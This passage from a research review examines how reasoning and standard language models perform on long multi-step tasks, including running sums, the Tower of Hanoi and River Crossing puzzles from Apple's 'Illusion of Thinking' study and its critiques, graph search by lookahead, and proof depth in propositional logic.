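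|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 88% | 86% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 95% |

Accuracy usually dropped even when the models were told that the draft was wrong. On an arithmetic puzzle, the solutions they wrote after seeing bad drafts were also closer in structure to those drafts than solutions written from scratch were.

Qwen3-32B is from the same family that ignored wrong totals in the running-sum test. But the running-sum history contained only totals, whereas the drafts contained full working on the same problem, and the instructions made the model read them. This difference fits the idea that a reasoning model is vulnerable when flawed reasoning stays in the context, and it suggests that training is not a complete explanation. A more direct test would be to leave Qwen3's old traces in the conversation during the running-sum task.

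### Errors that grow with depth

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion about reasoning models than the running-sum results, which make them look capable of very long tasks. Its main task gives the model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and a target order. The model has to find a series of swaps between neighboring items that produces the target, and write out the list after each swap. A puzzle's depth, which ranges from 1 to 60, is the smallest number of swaps that solves it.

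Accuracy fell faster than the compounding formula predicts. For GPT-4o, the researchers fitted an error rate that starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. Adding up the errors over d steps gives, approximately,

chance of no error = exp(−0.02d − 0.0005d²)

At a depth of 30, the predicted success rate is exp(−1.05), or 35%, and GPT-4o solved 34% of such puzzles. A constant error rate of 2% would give 55%. With the rising error rate, success falls to 50% at 22 steps rather than about 34. Guo and colleagues describe the decay over this range as "only mildly super-exponential".

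Guo and colleagues attribute the growing error rate to attention, which they think spreads more thinly over earlier text as a trace gets longer. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Wider measured spread correlates with lower accuracy, but both change with depth, and they estimate that the spread would account for only about 11% of the growth in errors. The deeper puzzles also use longer lists, so the model must copy more items correctly at every step, which could raise the error rate without any change in attention. They acknowledge that this task can't separate depth from list size. They found similar 50% points on other tasks where the size was fixed, but that doesn't show that the error rate rises during a run.

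Errors also came in clusters, with an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. This looks like self-conditioning, but the researchers observed the errors rather than inserting them, so a difficult stretch of a puzzle could have caused several in a row.

The four reasoning models had 50% points of 28 to 31 steps. The eight standard models, which wrote out their steps because the prompt told them to, had 50% points of 19 to 28. The gap between the classes on this task is therefore small when both write out their steps. The reasoning models ran at medium or default effort and might have done better at a higher setting. Differences of a few steps mean little, however. GPT-4o has a 50% point of 22 and Llama-3.3-70B one of 28, yet GPT-4o solved slightly more of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps (28% against 25%).

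The models solved 17–42% of those deeper puzzles on their own and 76–94% with a tool. The tool was an exact solver that finds the swaps itself, so the model only had to call it and report the result. The remaining failures came from formatting or copying mistakes. Because the gain comes from handing the task to an exact program, a less accurate tool would help less.

Other kinds of help made little difference. Telling the models how many swaps they needed raised accuracy by 4 to 7 percentage points, and encouraging them to reason for longer raised it by about one. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 perfect solutions added 0.9 points. Guo and colleagues take this as support for a limit set by the architecture, but one short training run on one small model is weak evidence for such a limit in transformers in general.

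### Do the two studies conflict?

The two tests differ in several ways, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. GPT-5 added more than 2,000 numbers in one response, while in the other study every model's accuracy fell below 50% by about 30 swaps.

| | Running sum in one response | Swapping puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Given in the prompt | Model has to find it |
| What the model keeps track of | One number | The order of 8 to 16 items |
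| Does the order of steps matter? | No | Yes |
| Strongest reasoning model tested | GPT-5 | o3 or o3-mini, at medium effort |
| Accuracy threshold | 80% | 50% |
| Output limit for reasoning models | 32,000 tokens | 8,192 tokens, not counting hidden traces |

Both tests included DeepSeek-R1, possibly in different versions, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results. DeepSeek-R1 added more than 100 numbers at 80% accuracy, but its accuracy on the puzzle fell to 50% at 29 swaps. By the compounding formula, that is an error rate of about 0.2% per step on the sum and 2.4% on the puzzle. The accuracy thresholds don't explain this difference, since the sum had the stricter one.

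Most of the difference probably comes from what counts as a step. To write the next line of a 16-item puzzle, the model has to copy 14 items unchanged and swap two, while a step in the sum changes a single number. The model can also fail at planning in the puzzle. A simple method, repeatedly swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order, solves it in the fewest possible moves, but a model may not use that method. In Guo and colleagues' sample of failed traces from all their tasks, 21% ended with the model declaring success too early and 11% got stuck in loops, while 62% involved mistakes in tracking or applying a step.

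Scoring doesn't seem to have made the puzzle harder. Guo and colleagues checked only whether the model's swaps led to the target, so they accepted longer routes, and also wrong intermediate lists if the swaps still worked. The output limit may have cut off some of the longest traces, which would make the fall at great depths look steeper than it is.

The results are therefore compatible, and in both studies accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. The two groups disagree about what sets the limit. Sinha and colleagues treat their results as observations about current models, which further training could change, whereas Guo and colleagues suspect that the transformer architecture sets it. He and colleagues trained small transformers that tracked five objects through 128 rearrangements without an error, which is evidence against a general limit of about 30 steps. However,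 five objects are easier to track than sixteen, so a limit could still exist for larger lists.

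## What happened when both classes were tested on puzzles of growing size?

In June 2025, six Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), which tested standard and reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules. On large enough puzzles, accuracy fell to zero in both classes. The study became the best-known comparison of the two classes, and the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered it. Critics published replies in June, and Apple answered them in a revision that November.

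### Four puzzles and two pairs of models

Apple's researchers used puzzles because their results on mathematics benchmarks were hard to interpret. On MATH-500, standard models matched reasoning models when both could generate the same number of tokens. The reasoning models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. Either long traces help more on harder problems, or the models had seen more of the older problems in training. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024 while the models scored lower, so the researchers suspected the second explanation. With puzzles, they could raise the difficulty one step at a time and have a program check every move.

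| Puzzle | Task | Size n | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Make red and blue checkers change places along a row with one gap, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other color | Checkers of each color | (n + 1)^2 − 1 |
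| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is present | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of blocks as one stack in a given order, moving only top blocks | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

The main experiment compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Apple chose these models because users could read their reasoning traces. Each response could run to 64,000 tokens, and each model made 25 attempts at every puzzle size. The simulator accepted any legal route to the goal, even one longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the whole attempt wrong.

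### Three regimes

On the smallest puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models scored higher. On the largest, both classes scored zero, although the reasoning models' scores fell to zero at a larger puzzle size. Apple calls these the three regimes of complexity.

| Puzzle | Size at which reasoning models collapsed | Fewest moves at that size |
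|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 to 8 disks | 127 to 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each color | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 pairs | 11 |
| Blocks World | About 30 blocks | Not stated |

These thresholds are approximate. Apple puts both models in each pair in the collapsed regime from about 8 disks and 30 blocks, but R1 still solved the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of its attempts and reached zero at 9 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs. Apple published curves of the standard models' earlier decline without the underlying values, so readers can only estimate where the accuracy of V3 and of Claude with thinking off began to fall. DeepSeek's R1 and V3 hardly differed on Checker Jumping. *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* (Song, Yue and Zhang, 2025) notes that both failed almost every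 puzzle with three or more checkers of each color.

A reasoning model spends many more tokens per attempt, so Apple also compared the pairs with equal token budgets, using pass@k. If a trace takes 20,000 tokens and a direct answer takes 1,000, the standard model gets 20 attempts for each one by the reasoning model, and succeeds if any of the 20 is right. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well or better by this measure too. On medium-sized puzzles, extra attempts did not make up for the missing trace, although they had on MATH-500. On the largest puzzles, neither class found a solution. The curves average all four puzzles, so the reasoning models' advantage could come mainly from one or two of them.

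### What the traces contained

The reasoning models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, until accuracy was close to collapse. They then used fewer, although they were still well below their token limits. The fall was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini, which Apple added to this part of the study, and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Apple also extracted every complete list of moves from Claude's traces and ran each through the simulator. On small puzzles, Claude usually found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it reached a correct solution only after wrong attempts. Tower of Hanoi traces for 8 or more disks contained almost no correct solutions. In failed responses, Claude often settled on a wrong answer early and used up its remaining tokens without abandoning it.

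In one sample trace, Claude found the three-move solution to a two-disk puzzle and then restated it six times. The trace quotes a description of the goal that is missing a disk, so a garbled prompt may have caused some of the rechecking. In another trace, for River Crossing with two pairs, Claude rejected three legal moves as violations, then made a move that left an actor with the wrong agent. It didn't notice the error, wrote "Perfect!" and submitted the wrong answer.

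Apple's researchers then put a recursive algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same number of disks. The researchers found this surprising because carrying out a known method should take much less computation than discovering one.

### Did the models run out of tokens?

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, argued that Apple had measured limits on output length. The arithmetic is simple if each move takes 10 tokens to write:

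| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one list of moves | Share of 64,000-token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 2% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 128% |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10,485,750 | 164 times the budget |

With 13 or more disks, even a perfect model would fail because listing all the moves would exceed the token budget. The exact token count per move hardly matters. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) assumes 8 tokens per move, which gives about 65,500 for 13 disks, still just over the budget. Apple's June version included puzzles with up to 20 disks, but the November revision removed every size above 12.

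Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi collapsed at 8 or 9 disks, even though a model could write out the full 8-disk solution 25 times within its token limit. Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the limit and argues that the models cut their answers short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Apple replied that the models make wrong moves long before length becomes a problem. With 10 disks, the first mistake typically came after about 100 of the 1,023 moves. A model that only cut its answer short would leave a legal but unfinished list. In *BeyondBench* (2025), by contrast, the standard version of Qwen3-4B made an illegal move at move 23 of a 7-disk puzzle, continued to move 63, and then output that all the disks had arrived. That many moves would solve a 6-disk puzzle, but seven disks need 127.

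An early draft of Lawsen's reply made a stronger claim. It assumed that models write out the whole list again at every step, which would take about 81,000 tokens for 7 disks and put the limit close to where accuracy fell. After readers pointed out that models go straight to the final list, Lawsen moved the calculation to an appendix. The idea still appears in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (October 2025), which describes token use on this puzzle as growing roughly quadratically.

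The best test of the length explanation is a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked the model for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position it had reached. No single response had to be long, yet the model still failed consistently once the puzzle had about 8 disks. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and struggled with as few as 4 disks. They often made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the goal.

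### Each extra disk doubles the number of moves

Khan and colleagues explain the Tower of Hanoi results better by pointing out that small errors compound. A model that gets 99.99% of moves right has only a 44% chance of solving the 13-disk puzzle. Apple did not compare its results with this baseline.

R1 solved 18.2% of attempts with 8 disks, which require 255 moves. This implies a rough accuracy of 99.3% per move. If that accuracy stayed constant, R1 would solve 43% of attempts with 7 disks, 3% with 9 and 0.1% with 10. A model with a true success rate of 3% has about a 47% chance of failing all 25 attempts, so a score of zero at 9 disks is unsurprising. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success, which looks like a sudden collapse when success is plotted against the number of disks.

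The calculation is approximate because it rests on a single score. With about 25 attempts, an observed 18% could reflect a true rate from under 10% to over 35%. Khan and colleagues criticize Apple for publishing no error bars. Step accuracy probably also falls during a run, as it did in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test.

Compounding could also explain a pattern that Apple took as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. The models sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with 10 disks. If a model got each step right 99.3% of the time at both sizes, about 28% of its attempts would contain a mistake within the first 50 moves, while about half would get through 100 moves without one.

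In its November revision, Apple reports running R1 at temperature 0 to rule out random sampling as the cause of the collapse. Accuracy still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9. This is weak evidence against compounding errors, because a model can make mistakes without any randomness if the wrong move is the most likely one. At temperature 0, all 25 attempts should also be nearly identical, so each puzzle size provides little more than one result. In Blocks World with four blocks, R1 solved 44.1% of attempts with sampling and none at temperature 0, which may mean only that its one fixed answer was wrong.

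Apple's other argument is stronger. River Crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and Checker Jumping with four checkers of each color takes 24. A model with 99.3% step accuracy should solve them about 93% and 85% of the time, but the models collapsed at these sizes. Errors compounding at the Tower of Hanoi rate therefore can't explain these failures. Lawsen points out that choosing each move in the Tower of Hanoi takes a small amount of work that doesn't grow with the number of disks, while River Crossing requires searching for a plan that won't break the safety rule later. Apple suggests that the models fail because the web contains few worked examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs. Both explanations could be true, and the study can't separate them.

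If the Tower of Hanoi failures are mostly slips in carrying out the moves, we would expect them to continue even when the prompt supplies the algorithm, as they did in Apple's test. That result still supports the narrower conclusion that the models had trouble executing a long procedure.

For the revision, Apple repeated this test on Checker Jumping and again saw no meaningful improvement. The pseudocode it supplied is a trial-and-error search, in which the model tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck. The model therefore still had to find the solution itself, although Apple says the model only had to execute the algorithm.

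### River crossings that nobody could solve

Lawsen's most damaging point is that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Apple used a two-person boat for puzzles with up to three pairs and a three-person boat for larger puzzles. Puzzles with six or more pairs can't be solved with a three-person boat, but Apple included them and counted every response as a failure, including any that correctly called the puzzle impossible.

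The November revision keeps only sizes below six pairs. Apple explains that larger groups need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem. It also notes that the accuracy of the models it tested had already collapsed at three pairs, a size that can be solved. This answers Lawsen's objection for those models, but not all reasoning models of 2025 had this weakness. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs and a boat that holds two.

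Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also gave Gemini 100 pairs and a boat for four, which it solved reliably. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat and bring another pair across on each trip, so nobody is separated from their agent. The solution has 197 crossings, but they repeat a simple pattern. Four or five pairs with a boat for three were much harder for Gemini, because few sequences of moves work. The number of pairs is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and accuracy plotted against it can fall and then rise again.

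### Should the models have had tools?

Apple didn't let the models run code. As a partial alternative, Lawsen asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Their answers were very accurate and took under 5,000 tokens, whereas the full list of moves would take about 328,000, but Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable success rate. The test shows that the models knew the method but not that they could carry it out, because the same textbook program works for 3 disks or 15.

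Khan and colleagues gave two models a Python interpreter. Without it, the reasoning model o4-mini failed River Crossing with five pairs and a boat that holds three. In some failed attempts, it declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o both solved the five-pair puzzle, each writing a program that searches through all the possible positions.

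The models differed on the river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, where both treated a full search as impractical. GPT-4o wrote a program for a flawed plan, ran it and submitted the result. o4-mini's first plan was also wrong, but it simulated the crossings, found that the plan failed and switched to one that worked. One documented case per model is little evidence of how often either would succeed.

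Song and colleagues ran a broader comparison on Apple's puzzles, using three setups. In the first, the model wrote a program and a Python interpreter ran it. In the second, the model wrote something like a program and worked through it itself. In the third, the model used a scratchpad to write part of the answer, record the current position and continue in a new response. With tools, the reasoning models consistently outperformed their standard counterparts and solved some River Crossing and Blocks World puzzles they had previously failed. Both classes still failed on some problems. Song and colleagues kept Apple's boat sizes, so any River Crossing puzzle with six or more pairs would have been unsolvable in their tests too.

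Apple replies that it wanted to measure reasoning, and that programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data. The revision compares the test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand even though software could do it. That is a fair defense of an experiment on whether a model can follow a long procedure in text, since an interpreter would do that work for the model. But Apple's results are then little guide to what a model can do with its usual tools, and they can't support a general claim that reasoning models fail at complex problems. The tool experiments also show that the trace can help in a way Apple's test missed, since a reasoning model may be better at noticing that its program is wrong.

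### Why do models write less when the puzzle is too hard?

At least one other model shows the same fall in reasoning tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro used more tokens per request as the number of disks grew, then fewer once it began to fail at around 8 disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues looked at tokens per request because the total for a run depends on when the model makes its first mistake. They suggest that the model implicitly recognizes when a task is beyond it. But when two copies of Gemini worked together, token use stayed high even on puzzles they couldn't solve.

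Apple interprets the decline as a limit on how far reasoning can scale, while Lawsen thinks models avoid long outputs. Training could also cause the decline if the reward penalizes every token, as in the one Raschka reconstructs for Inkling, because a short trace would then score higher on a puzzle that the model almost never solves. Apple's experiments don't distinguish among these explanations. *Lost in Context* (2026) studies a related idea, "context anxiety", using Tower of Hanoi prompts to measure how models behave and how much effort they estimate a task will take when the context is long.

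### What remains of the three regimes

Apple's best-supported finding is that reasoning models do better than standard models on medium-sized puzzles. This advantage appeared in both pairs of models and remained when the standard models got extra attempts, and the objections give no reason to doubt it. The result on small puzzles is also plausible but less important, because standard models can already solve those puzzles.

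The collapse on large puzzles also remains once the impossible sizes are removed, but the evidence doesn't establish that it is a "fundamental" limitation, as Apple described it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse looks much like ordinary error accumulation on a task that doubles in length with every disk. In River Crossing, the size at which it occurs depends heavily on the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* used the voting system from the previous section to complete the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, with each model call making one move. Models can therefore make the individual moves reliably enough if something else catches the errors.

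### Newer tests

The broadest recent test is *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026). It used nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing, to test models such as GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped, often by more than 50%, beyond a size that depended on the task. Longer reasoning did not reliably help, and improvement on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

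This is good evidence that reasoning models from 2025 still had limits on such puzzles, but weak evidence about the cause. The researchers define the collapse threshold as the steepest point on the accuracy curve, which every falling curve has, even one that falls gradually. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually, yet their formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a sharp drop even when the error rate is constant. They also kept the token budget fixed as the puzzles got harder, so some failures on the largest puzzles may be truncated answers, a problem critics had raised about Apple's study. Because they ran the models in their thinking modes, the results can't show whether the two classes differ.

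Two other studies could separate these causes. *LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping in the prompt and makes the model write the position after every move, which shows whether it chose a wrong move or lost track of the pieces. In another condition, the model sees only the current position and makes one move, so earlier mistakes can't influence it. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplies a rule for a 10-disk Tower of Hanoi and asks for only the first 30 moves, which take about 300 tokens, too few for output length to matter.

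No one appears to have published results on Apple's four puzzles for models released in 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Users can't turn off thinking in those two models, so no one could repeat Apple's comparison in full on them.

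## Which kinds of task favour a model that writes out its steps?

Apple's puzzles got harder as they got larger, but a larger puzzle can be harder in several ways. Two tasks with the same number of steps can differ in how many branches a solver has to search, how far ahead it has to look before choosing one, and how much of its earlier text it needs at each step. Two small graphs, made of points joined by one-way arrows, illustrate this. In each, the solver has to find a route from S to G.

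| Graph | Arrows | Branches at S | Steps to G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | S → A → B → C → G | 1 | 4 |
| Star | S → A → B → C → D, S → E → F → H → G, and S → J → K → L → M | 3 | 4 |

In the chain, only one arrow leaves S, so the first move is obvious. In the star, three arrows leave S, and nothing nearby shows which one leads to G. The solver has to look four steps ahead, or work backward from G, before it can make its first move. The star also requires more memory. A solver at B in the chain needs to know only where it is. One that has reached the dead end at D in the star also needs to know which branches it has tried, which it may have written down many lines earlier.

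The theory of serial tasks explains why a long chain of dependent steps can require a written trace. It doesn't predict how well real models handle these other differences, which three recent studies examined separately.

### Many varied problems or a few long ones

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) built a collection of more than 23 million statements in propositional logic, which joins simple claims with "and", "or" and "implies". The model has to determine whether a statement is true regardless of whether its parts are true. For example, "p implies (p or q)" is always true, but "p implies q" is not.

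The researchers trained two versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. One version learned to write a proof before its verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. The researchers trained both on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs. The proofs were in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and included dead ends as well as the steps that worked.

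Depth in this study is the number of distinct stages in a proof, counting dead ends. Breadth is the number of different statements in a family at a given size, so it measures how varied the problems are, not how many branches each one has. A star with many branches to search would be deep, because each failed branch adds stages. In the title, a round loaf stands for broad, shallow families and a long thin loaf for narrow, deep ones.

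These are the results for the largest Qwen models tested:

| Family of statements | Shape | Verdict only | Proof first | Proofs that never reached a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connectives | Broad, shallow | 78.6% | 88.3% | 2.3% |
| "Implies" only | Broad, shallow | 34.8% | 76.4% | 1.9% |
| Is this item in the list? | Narrow | 100% | 96.6% | 3.0% |
| Pigeonhole problems | Narrow, very deep | 83.4% | 36.6% | 49.4% |

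The Kempner Institute's *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, concludes that writing out steps helps when a task has many varied problems of a few steps each, and hurts when its problems vary little and require long chains of steps.

Almost all the evidence that writing out steps lowers accuracy comes from the pigeonhole problems, where half of the proofs ran past the 32,000-token limit without reaching a verdict. About two thirds of the finished proofs reached the right verdict. That is still worse than answering directly, but most of the gap comes from the unfinished proofs. On the list problems, the gap is about as large as the share of unfinished proofs.

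The largest gain from writing proofs also comes partly from a mismatch between the training and test data. In the "implies" family, 99% of the training statements were true, but only 14% of the test statements were. The verdict-only models kept answering "true" and identified only 27% of the false statements. When Tong and colleagues gave true and false statements equal weight, the advantage of writing a proof shrank from 42 percentage points to between 7 and 11.

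The researchers did rule out one other explanation for the gains, that the first group had just learned more logic from the proofs. They took models already trained on proofs and trained some of them further on verdicts alone. The models that continued to write proofs still did better than these on the two broad families and worse on the two narrow ones.

### Deep proofs, shallow answers

An answer can take few steps to find even when its proof is long. To prove that an item is in a list, the Lean proof works through the "or"s one at a time, but a model can look at the whole list at once and find the item in a single pass. The pigeonhole problems are harder in general, and some need exponentially long proofs. But Tong and colleagues made their 51,000 pigeonhole statements from only 36 underlying conditions, by placing the brackets in every possible way. A verdict-only model may have learned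 to recognize some of those conditions regardless of where the brackets were.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used a task without such shortcuts. They gave models star graphs like the one above, with branches of equal length, and asked for the first point on the branch that leads to the target. Without written steps, fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to beat guessing only on branches of up to five steps. GPT-5.4, with reasoning off and some examples in the prompt, managed seven. Larger models could handle more branches but not much longer ones. Models trained to write the route backward from the target solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

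On these graphs, greater depth favors writing out the steps, the opposite of the pigeonhole result. Depth probably favors direct answers only when the model can find the answer without following the chain.

Tong and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason why a long trace could be a handicap. They trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether two symbols belong to the same branch. Its trace lists every symbol on the second symbol's branch, and the model has to notice whether the first symbol appears among them. In practice, this small network averages everything it has read. If it has read L symbols, each represented by a list of random numbers with variance 1, the average has variance 1/L when all the symbols are different. When one appears twice, the variance is (L + 2)/L², which is larger by a factor of

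1 + 2/L

With 10 symbols, the repetition raises the variance by 20%, but with 100 it raises it by only 2%. A wider network can detect smaller differences. With H numbers per symbol and a branch of length L, though, its advantage over guessing is at most proportional to √H/L. To handle a branch twice as long, the network with a trace has to be about four times as wide, while a network that answers directly needs to be only twice as wide. However, the direct network's accuracy on pairs farther apart than those in training falls as the number of branches grows, which doesn't happen with the network that has a trace.

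The researchers don't claim that this explains the pigeonhole results. It probably applies less to large models, which can attend to a matching symbol instead of averaging the whole list. The logic experiments have limited relevance to reasoning models, because the trained models copied one fixed style of proof. A model trained by reinforcement learning can develop its own way of working, and might learn to take a shortcut when one exists.

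### How far can a model follow a graph?

The most detailed results for commercial models come from Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*. They measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search needed to settle the first move when each round extends every branch by one step. The star graph has a lookahead of four. The chain has a lookahead of one, however long it is, because the first move is forced.

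The researchers generated graphs with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and between 2 and 16 branches at the start. They gave each graph to the model as a shuffled list of arrows and asked for the whole route. All the models tested on small lookaheads did well there, but their accuracy fell to zero as the lookahead grew. This happened earlier for the standard models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, than for the reasoning models R1 and o3-mini, whose accuracy fell at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, or less when there were more branches. The researchers could afford to test o3 only at lookaheads of 300 and 512, where it solved 10% of the graphs with two branches and none of the others.

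They also tested chains up to 1,536 steps long, which require no search. The models did better on these than on graphs with two branches, but they still failed on the longest chains. When the arrows were listed in the order of the route, however, every model was nearly perfect. The models could therefore write out a very long route, but they had difficulty picking the right arrow from a shuffled list hundreds of times in a row.

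Rameshkumar and colleagues take the failures on chains as evidence that the models don't truly generalize, but a very small error rate per step could also explain them. By the compounding formula, a model needs a per-step error rate below about 1 in 2,200 to have an even chance of completing 1,536 steps. Such a low rate is much easier to achieve in the ordered version, where each step is little more than copying the next item.

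Running out of tokens doesn't explain the reasoning models' failures. They rarely reached their limits, and they wrote less as the lookahead increased, as Apple's models had done on the hardest puzzles. Their responses also used arrows from the beginning of the prompt, so the software hadn't cut off the question. V3 and GPT-4o did reach their limits at many lookaheads, so token limits could explain part of the gap between the classes.

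The models failed much earlier when the researchers turned the graphs into sentences such as "If someone is movo, then they are retil" and asked only for the next step of a proof. R1 and o3 began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Accuracy leveled off near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, as it would if the models were guessing.

Newer models still have trouble with this kind of search. Tran and Saparov (2026), in *GraphNIAH*, published in October, asked eight models whether one scientific paper is connected to another through a series of citations. The model had to find the citations in about 200,000 tokens of text. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 83–87% of the questions right when the route contained up to 16 papers, but 59% when it contained 32. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 75% with 8 papers to 54% with 32. (These figures also include multiple-choice questions and questions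 that ask for a count.)

On the yes-or-no questions with 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" almost every time, so their accuracy was no better than guessing. To establish that the answer is "no", a solver must check every route from the first paper, and these models seem to have stopped before doing so. In a related test, Tran and Saparov added the option "none of these" to multiple-choice questions that always had a correct answer. The accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 68% to 14%, and it wrote about half as much.

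Telling the models to reason for longer made little difference. Luna improved from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort while writing eight times as much, but two other models showed no reliable gain. The researchers ran at most 100 questions per setting, so they could have missed small effects. These numbers aren't comparable with the 2025 lookaheads, because finding one citation in a text as long as a novel is harder than finding one arrow in a list.

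### Why it helps to restate the current state

The third study, *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026), examines how much earlier text each step requires. It considers tasks in which the last c tokens determine what can come next. Every trace is then a path through a de Bruijn graph, where each point is a possible sequence of c tokens and each arrow adds a token at the end and drops the oldest one.

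With two tokens, a and b, and c = 2, the points are aa, ab, ba and bb. Adding the token a to ab leads to ba. There are more than a million possible traces of 20 tokens, but a model that has learned the graph's eight arrows can produce all of them.

Real tasks use a part of such a graph that has no loops, so that every trace ends in an answer. Nadgir and colleagues prove that the number of training examples needed grows at most in proportion to the number of arrows. If the examples are a random sample of all complete traces, then on average

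examples needed ≤ number of arrows / ε

where ε is the share of traces that still contain an arrow the model hasn't seen. About 20 examples per arrow are therefore enough to cover 95% of the traces. Rare arrows don't matter much, since few traces contain them.

The examples can also be short. In the graphs the paper analyzes, every arrow is part of some complete trace with at most 2c + 1 steps, because c new tokens replace everything in the window. A model can therefore learn all the arrows from short problems and combine them to solve long ones. Small transformers trained on artificial traces behaved roughly as predicted and handled some traces longer than any in their training data.

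Most written work isn't arranged like this, but a developer can change that by training the model to restate the current state, meaning everything it needs in order to continue. Take the equation −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One trace lists only the operations, which are to subtract 10, divide by −4, subtract 13 and divide by 2. The model then has to work out the combined effect of all four when it gives the answer. Another trace writes out the equation after each operation:

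- −4(2x + 13) = −132
- 2x + 13 = 33
- 2x = 20
- x = 10

Each line now depends only on the one before it, as in the table of five cups.

The researchers trained small Qwen models on both kinds of trace. The model that restated the equation after every operation got 97.3% of the problems right. The one that listed only the operations got 58.7%, hardly better than the 56.4% of a model trained to answer immediately. Length alone doesn't explain this gain. On questions about stories, a model that kept track of who believed what scored 86.6%, while one that wrote nearly as much but only narrated the changes scored 43.8%.

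A drawback of restating the state is that an error in one state carries over to the next. When the researchers inserted random but mathematically valid operations into the traces at a rate of 30%, the model that restated the equation solved 190 problems and the one that listed only operations solved 428. The second model seems to have been more robust because its answers didn't depend much on its steps. Even without the inserted operations, about one in six of its correct answers followed an incorrect derivation.

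The equation results support only part of the claim about longer tasks. The model that restated the equation was about equally accurate on short and long problems up to 12 operations, the maximum in its training data, but its accuracy dropped considerably beyond that. Longer equations may contain numbers or combinations it hadn't seen, which would be new arrows.

### How much of its trace does a reasoning model use?

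Nadgir and colleagues then tested Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on ordinary benchmarks. They let the models read only the question and a short window of the most recent tokens, and looked for the window size that preserved 75% of the models' normal accuracy.

| Benchmark | Window for Qwen3-14B | Window for Qwen3-32B | Typical length of a correct trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70 tokens | 40 tokens | About 1,000 tokens |
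| MATH-500 | 400 tokens | 400 tokens | About 4,000 tokens |
| GPQA Diamond | 900 tokens | 600 tokens | About 6,000 tokens |

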